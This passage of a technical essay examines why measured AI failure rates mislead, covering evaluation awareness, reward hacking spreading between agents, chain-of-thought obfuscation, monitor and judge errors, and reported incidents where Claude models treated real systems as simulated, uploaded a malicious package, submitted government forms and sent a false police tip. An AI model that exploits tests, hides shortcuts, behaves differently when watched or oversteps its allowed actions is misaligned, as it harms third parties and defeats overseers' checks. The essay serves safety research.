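Small changes can build up over a long episode. If the transition probabilities at each step shift by a total variation distance of 0.01, the distributions over whole 100-step episodes can differ by up to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. A developer who allows for the full difference may find that no useful policy meets the limit. The usual algorithms give even more pessimistic estimates, because they choose the worst case separately for each state to keep the calculation manageable.

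### Inputs that the test never contained

Reweighting can't help with an input that was impossible in the test, because the likelihood ratio is infinite and there is no test result to reweight. If all the test trips took place in summer, we can't learn how the van handles snow by reweighting them. A CVaR limit has the same gap, because it covers only reweightings of cases that the test distribution could produce. The total variation bound covers new inputs, but only because it treats every one as a failure.

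An input can also be possible in the test but missing from the sample. In the example with a ratio of 21, the group grows from 0.05% of inputs to 1.05%, a total variation distance of 0.01. A test of 1,000 inputs drawn before that change has a 61% chance of including none from the group.

Some robust methods let each test input move a limited distance instead of changing its weight. This covers new inputs that resemble old ones if similar inputs carry similar risks. That assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

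### Forecasts compared with behaviour in use

The best public evidence on how much failure rates shift in practice comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent conversations with one ChatGPT model, removed the last answer from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then graded the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, the researchers applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

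Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts as a whole were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were more accurate mainly for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most.

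The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and then acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo answers in its own real conversations. The rates still differed from those in actual use, so the simulation itself was a source of error. They calculated that with a perfect simulation, the change in users' conversations would have made the forecast wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category.

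For ordinary chat over a few months, the inputs changed too little to ruin a forecast. The study provides much less evidence about very rare failures, because it was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 answers. It also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a larger shift by replacing OpenAI's recent conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Although these conversations were two to three years old, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations and contains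 little work of this kind, so it provides few relevant cases for those forecasts.

### When a model recognizes the test

A chatbot may behave differently in a test than in real use, even if it gets the same kinds of request, when something reveals which is which. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of its work and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of records from six groups of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of these judgements.

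A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never fails when it takes an input for a test, and fails 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real queries for tests, its failure rates are

$$0.01 \times 1\% = 0.01\% \text{ in the test}, \qquad 0.95 \times 1\% = 0.95\% \text{ in use}.$$

A measured rate of 1 in 10,000 again becomes about 1 in 100. Running a million tests instead of a thousand would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. Reweighting the results would require knowing which inputs the model had failed to recognize as tests, and a test of 1,000 inputs would include only about ten of those.

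A model can recognize a test without acting on that knowledge, but OpenAI has acknowledged that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In one set of tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 27% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

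*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a particular marker when it is being tested. Adding a sentence that said the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Because the researchers trained the model to behave this way, the experiment can't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary models, but it shows that one sentence can nearly eliminate it.

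One possible remedy is to alter a model's internal activity during a test so that it can't tell the test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for signs of test recognition inside 35 open models and typically found the clearest ones just before the middle layer. After a change at three layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a score for telling tests from real use fell from 0.676 to 0.552, where 0.5 is chance. But the developer then has a failure rate for the altered model, not the one people will use.

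More realistic tests avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 suspected a test in 5.1% of Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Coding tasks are harder to imitate because a model can inspect files and run commands. When the researchers had another model invent the results of those commands, a judge shown real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulating model access to the original code, past results and read-only network services raised that to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

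A test can contain suspicious features and still be representative. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that if the same tasks occur in real use, any suspicion the tasks themselves arouse will occur there too. The institute therefore collected real coding work by its own staff to separate clues in the tasks from clues in the surroundings.

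### Real systems mistaken for simulations

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, which supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

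Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic doubts that the model's behaviour was an honest mistake. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a different incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

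Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't shown anything this serious, but they had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no legitimate solution. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. Few of those transcripts are likely to have put a model in such a situation, so seven in 481 million is probably a poor estimate of how often models fail in one. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

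Those percentages probably overstate the risk in real use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated its surroundings or the people it encountered as fake, which they were in the recreation. Anthropic can't be sure how the same models would act if they mistook a real situation for a fake one.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported a further set of unintended actions by its models on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local governments. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* lists the main kinds: exploiting software flaws to run commands, submitting forms the models shouldn't have, and getting around restrictions on public data. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. In most cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During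 Internal Tests*, a model couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run the calculations itself. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. These changes of setting are ordinary, but an action that is harmless on a practice page can have consequences on a live one, and the model may not detect the difference.

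Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

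### A cheat that spreads from agent to agent

When AI agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a failure can make further failures more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

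When agents based on the model GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work, where an automatic check marked each program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Reweighting the results from lone agents could not have predicted this, because none of them had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. A first cheat can also be likely even when the individual rate is low. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one does. In Vaid's teams the rate was higher, and 33% of agents cheated before the record contained anything. The cause was a sentence stating that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.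 Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

The effect varied between models. Among agents based on GPT-4.1, 9% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% did when it contained one. For GPT-5.6-terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A developer therefore can't tell whether a model will copy its teammates' cheating by testing the model alone.

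Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where agents saw the code of six neighbours without labels. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task. All the tasks were also impossible to pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The study therefore doesn't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary work.

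Something similar may have happened when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. Redwood Research quotes one agent that recognized the attack as out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the message board where others were sharing exploits only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the apparent spread of cheating may therefore be due to which agents found the board rather than what they read there.

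### Monitoring after release

One response to all these difficulties is to keep measuring the failure rate after release. If it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a developer who checks 300 random outputs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Real use also includes the new inputs that the test lacked, and it lacks most of the clues that could help a model detect a test.

Rarer failures take longer to notice. If the rate rises from one in a million to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs to check about 30,000 outputs for the same chance of seeing a failure. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day would produce about 4,000 failures an hour. Discovering a failure can also take much longer than the sampling requires. Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. One of the four cybersecurity incidents dated from January 2026,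 but Anthropic's first search for such cases missed the relevant transcripts, and the company found them only in August.

Some harm happens too quickly to reverse. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. A chatbot can't take back instructions for making a weapon once someone has read them.

Correcting a mistake may not remove its influence on other agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

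Monitors that block actions before they happen avoid much of this problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents. But a blocking system built for ordinary coding work would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of an internal research model's in a third incident.

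A monitor is usually another learned model, so its failure rate can also change with the inputs. Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the model's written claims that everything was simulated were removed from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50%. Two layers of protection can fail together in this way, because the model and its monitor both wrongly treated the same unusual situation as simulated.

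Developers can limit the damage from a shift in inputs by releasing a system gradually. If they pause after 10,000 queries to check all the answers, a failure rate of 1 in 100 causes about 100 failures, compared with 10 million if nobody checks until after a billion queries. As in the low-stakes situations that Christiano describes, this works only if the first hundred failures are tolerable.

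## Does the measured cost capture the harm?

Releasing a system gradually limits the damage only if someone recognizes the failures as they happen. Chatbot developers mostly rely on a cost model or another automated judge to detect them. Any limit on cost, whether average or worst-case, then applies to the judge's score rather than the harm itself. A formal proof has the same weakness when its specification omits part of what people meant.

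Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and the chatbot refuses half the time and helps half the time. The judge catches 98% of the harmful answers, so 1% of all answers are harmful and get past it. The system writes $N$ answers, discards those the judge flags and sends the most helpful of the rest, or a refusal if none is left. A harmful answer is more helpful to this user than a refusal, so the system sends a harmful answer with probability

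$$1 - 0.99^N.$$

This is 1% for one answer, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The measured rate of harm is zero in every case, because the system never sends an answer that the judge flagged. Although the judge still misses only 2% of the harmful answers the chatbot writes, every harmful answer the user receives is one it missed.

Training has a similar effect. It makes harmful answers more likely when the judge misses them and they score well for helpfulness, so the judge's error rate before training is a poor guide to its error rate afterwards. If the judge never understates the harm of any answer by more than some amount $e$, then a limit of $d$ on the average, the CVaR or the maximum of the cost ensures a limit of $d + e$ on the same measure of the harm. A small average error on a set of test answers doesn't ensure this.

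### Cost models that learn from comparisons

Safe RLHF's cost model learns from safety labels and from comparisons between answers. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, since five answers have five labels but ten possible comparisons. People comparing two harmless answers still have to rank one as more harmful, which raises its cost.

In their example, a very safe answer has a cost of $-0.9$. A second answer is also safe, but people always rank it as the more harmful of the two. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, training picks the second answer's cost $c$ to minimize

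$$-N\log\sigma(c+0.9) \;-\; K\log\sigma(-c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The comparisons push $c$ up and the labels push it down. The two balance when

$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(c)\,\big(1+e^{c+0.9}\big).$$

With five answers, $N/K$ is 2 and $c$ is about 0.1. Any cost above 0 counts as unsafe, so the cost model mislabels a safe answer.

Two simplifications make the example less general. First, it treats all ten comparisons as if they were between the same two answers. In a real set of five answers, each appears in only four comparisons, and comparisons with worse answers push its cost down. Second, the example fixes the safer answer's cost at $-0.9$. If training could lower that cost too, costs of $-20$ and $-10$ would fit both the ranking and the labels almost perfectly. So comparisons don't have to cause this error, although they may in a network that can't fit every score freely.

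The remedy that Pandit and colleagues propose is to drop the comparisons and train the cost model only on absolute labels, safe or unsafe. They trained such a model on Safe RLHF's data and tested both cost models on the same 1,000 answers:

| Cost model | Safe answers flagged | Unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 422 of 466 | 0 of 534 |
| Absolute labels | 22 of 466 | 8 of 534 |

The absolute labels greatly improved accuracy, but the original model's errors were all false alarms. A developer worried only about missed harm would have preferred the original model on this test.

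False alarms can still undermine safety training. The original model seems to react to individual words. For example, it flagged a reply that called social engineering dangerous and unethical and told the user not to attempt it. A chatbot trained against that model's scores can reduce its cost by avoiding such words, without becoming any safer.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the effects of changing the cost model and changing the form of the constraint. They trained four chatbots and had people judge the answers. With the original cost model and the Lagrangian method, 64.0% of answers were safe. Replacing the Lagrangian method with a fixed penalty raised this to 70.3%, replacing the cost model raised it to 75.3%, and replacing both raised it to 93.6%. The cost model made more difference than the form of the constraint, but the gain from changing both was much larger than the sum of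 the separate gains. The test prompts came from the team's own collection, which probably favoured its method.

The new cost model still rates some harmful answers as safe. Of 1,000 answers from the fully retrained chatbot, it rated 898 as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. Of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot, which wasn't trained against this cost model, it rated 786 as safe, and the experts judged 72 of those unsafe. So in this test, training against the cost model didn't increase the number of harmful answers it missed.

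### Why the size of the largest errors matters

RLHF has a common safeguard against a flawed score, a penalty for moving far from the original model. The hope is that the score stays accurate for answers like those it was trained on. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $U$ the learned reward, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the original, averaged over the new model's answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this safeguard can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

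They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Suppose the probability of a reward above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, so one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A new model could give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the original. Its average reward would be at least 10 higher, but its divergence from the original would be only about 0.15. If it instead scored above a million once in every 100,000 answers, the average would again rise by at least 10, and the divergence would be about 0.0003. By contrast, if rewards followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

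If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, some models have an enormous average reward, almost no divergence and no more true value than the original. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such models. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true value could also improve. They consider failure more likely when the developer caps the divergence, because exaggerating a few errors then raises the reward with less divergence than improving the answers does.

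A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the same argument applies to a limit on average cost. If the cost model very occasionally gives a harmful answer a cost of $-1{,}000$, a few such answers can offset the costs of many others. Bounding the cost from below, as $\max(C, 0)$ does, prevents this. But a judge with bounded scores can still miss harm, as the yes-or-no judge in the crime example does. Capping the cost from above would also treat a catastrophe like a moderate harm. Kwa and colleagues point out a similar problem with a trading system whose rewards are capped, which has no incentive to take account of huge losses.

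The theory is more encouraging for light-tailed errors. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. But the independence condition is doubtful. For example, suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except for mediocre answers, those with a true value between $-1$ and $1$, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero, yet a score above 5 is more than 10,000 times as likely to come from a mediocre answer as from one whose true value is above 5.

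Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's rewards for random strings of tokens. The larger model's rewards for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings, but a chatbot that gave the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

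This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. In earlier experiments, optimizing a learned reward too hard made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward's errors in those experiments depended on the answers' true value. If so, light tails alone offer little protection.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

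Optimization can also remove the evidence that a judge relies on. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that reading the chain of thought can work far better than monitoring only what a model does, even when the monitor is weaker than the model it monitors.

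Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when a penalty for shortcuts applies to the written reasoning too. It analyses an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

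A developer who counted only the mentions would have seen a 61% improvement. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the drop. This is one comparison between small runs, and it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

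Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. But a developer can train against a monitor by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time.

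Silent hacking can also develop when nobody penalizes the reasoning. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded those wrong answers. After ordinary training, 88% of responses were undetected hacks. When the researchers first taught the model to admit when a hint had influenced it, 6% were. This drop came mainly from the model admitting the influence much more often, so the method helps a monitor find hacks but doesn't necessarily prevent them.

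The newest models hack less often in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark of 25 scenarios from the security startup Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while several other companies' models were above 10%. Even at 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat has a 55% chance of doing so at least once.

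### How often automated judges are wrong

A judge that misses about 2% of harmful answers is realistic under good conditions. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people labelled 500 answers without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe answers and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. The paper concludes that its measured attack success rates are upper limits on the true rates. That is reasonable for those answers, since false alarms greatly outnumbered misses, but it might not hold for a model trained against the judge.

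Judges can be much less accurate on answers unlike those their developers checked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on answers from different models and under different attacks, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. One widely used judge was right on only 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests, and on 58% of another's. A developer who compares two chatbots with such a judge may be measuring differences in the judge's accuracy instead of differences in safety.

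If harm is rare, a judge can also agree with people most of the time and still be useless. In a pilot test in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge gave the same safety label as a human on 72.2% of 54 items, but on none of the 11 the human had labelled risky. A judge that called everything safe would have agreed 79.6% of the time. The test was small, and a single person wrote and labelled the items. But the problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

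Developers sometimes use several judges and check whether they agree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measured agreement on six safety criteria and found that it varied with the criterion and the type of harm. When judges disagree, at least one is wrong, but judges that agree can all be wrong if they make the same mistakes. Measuring agreement also requires the judges to score the same answers. For example, Peng and colleagues report different safety rates from a cost model and from GPT-4, but this doesn't show that the two disagree, because they judged answers to different prompts.

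### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer can correct an automated estimate by having people label a small random sample of the same answers. The corrected rate is the judge's rate on all $N$ answers plus the average difference between the human label $H$ and the judge's label $J$ on the $n$ answers that people checked:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(H_j - J_j\big).$$

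Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge flags 3% of 100,000 answers. People check 1,000 of them and find that the judge missed ten harmful answers and wrongly flagged five harmless ones. The correction adds $(10-5)/1{,}000$, or 0.5 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 3.5%. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 2,200 human labels.

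This works however bad the judge is, although a bad judge saves little labelling. But people have to label a fresh sample whenever the model or its users change. It is tempting to reuse the judge's old error rates instead. In the *SARSteer* sample, the judge caught 98.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 13.7% of safe ones. If it flags 20% of a new set of answers, the implied rate of harm is

$$\frac{0.200 - 0.137}{0.984 - 0.137} \approx 7.4\%.$$

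If the new model has learned to write harmful answers that the judge catches only half the time, the same 20% implies that about 17% of its answers are harmful. The developer would then approve a model that exceeds a 10% limit.

Fresh labels don't help much with rare harm. If people check 1,000 answers and find no harmful ones that the judge missed, the $3/p$ rule shows only that the judge misses harm in fewer than about 0.3% of answers. For a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day, that could still be up to about 3 million answers. The correction also adjusts only the average, so it can't show which harmful answers the judge missed. A filter that relies on the judge will keep letting them through.

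The human labels may be wrong too. Safe RLHF's annotators often disagreed about safety, and a person may see nothing wrong with plausible but dangerous code. If people and the judge miss the same harm, the difference $H_j - J_j$ is zero and the correction leaves the error in place.
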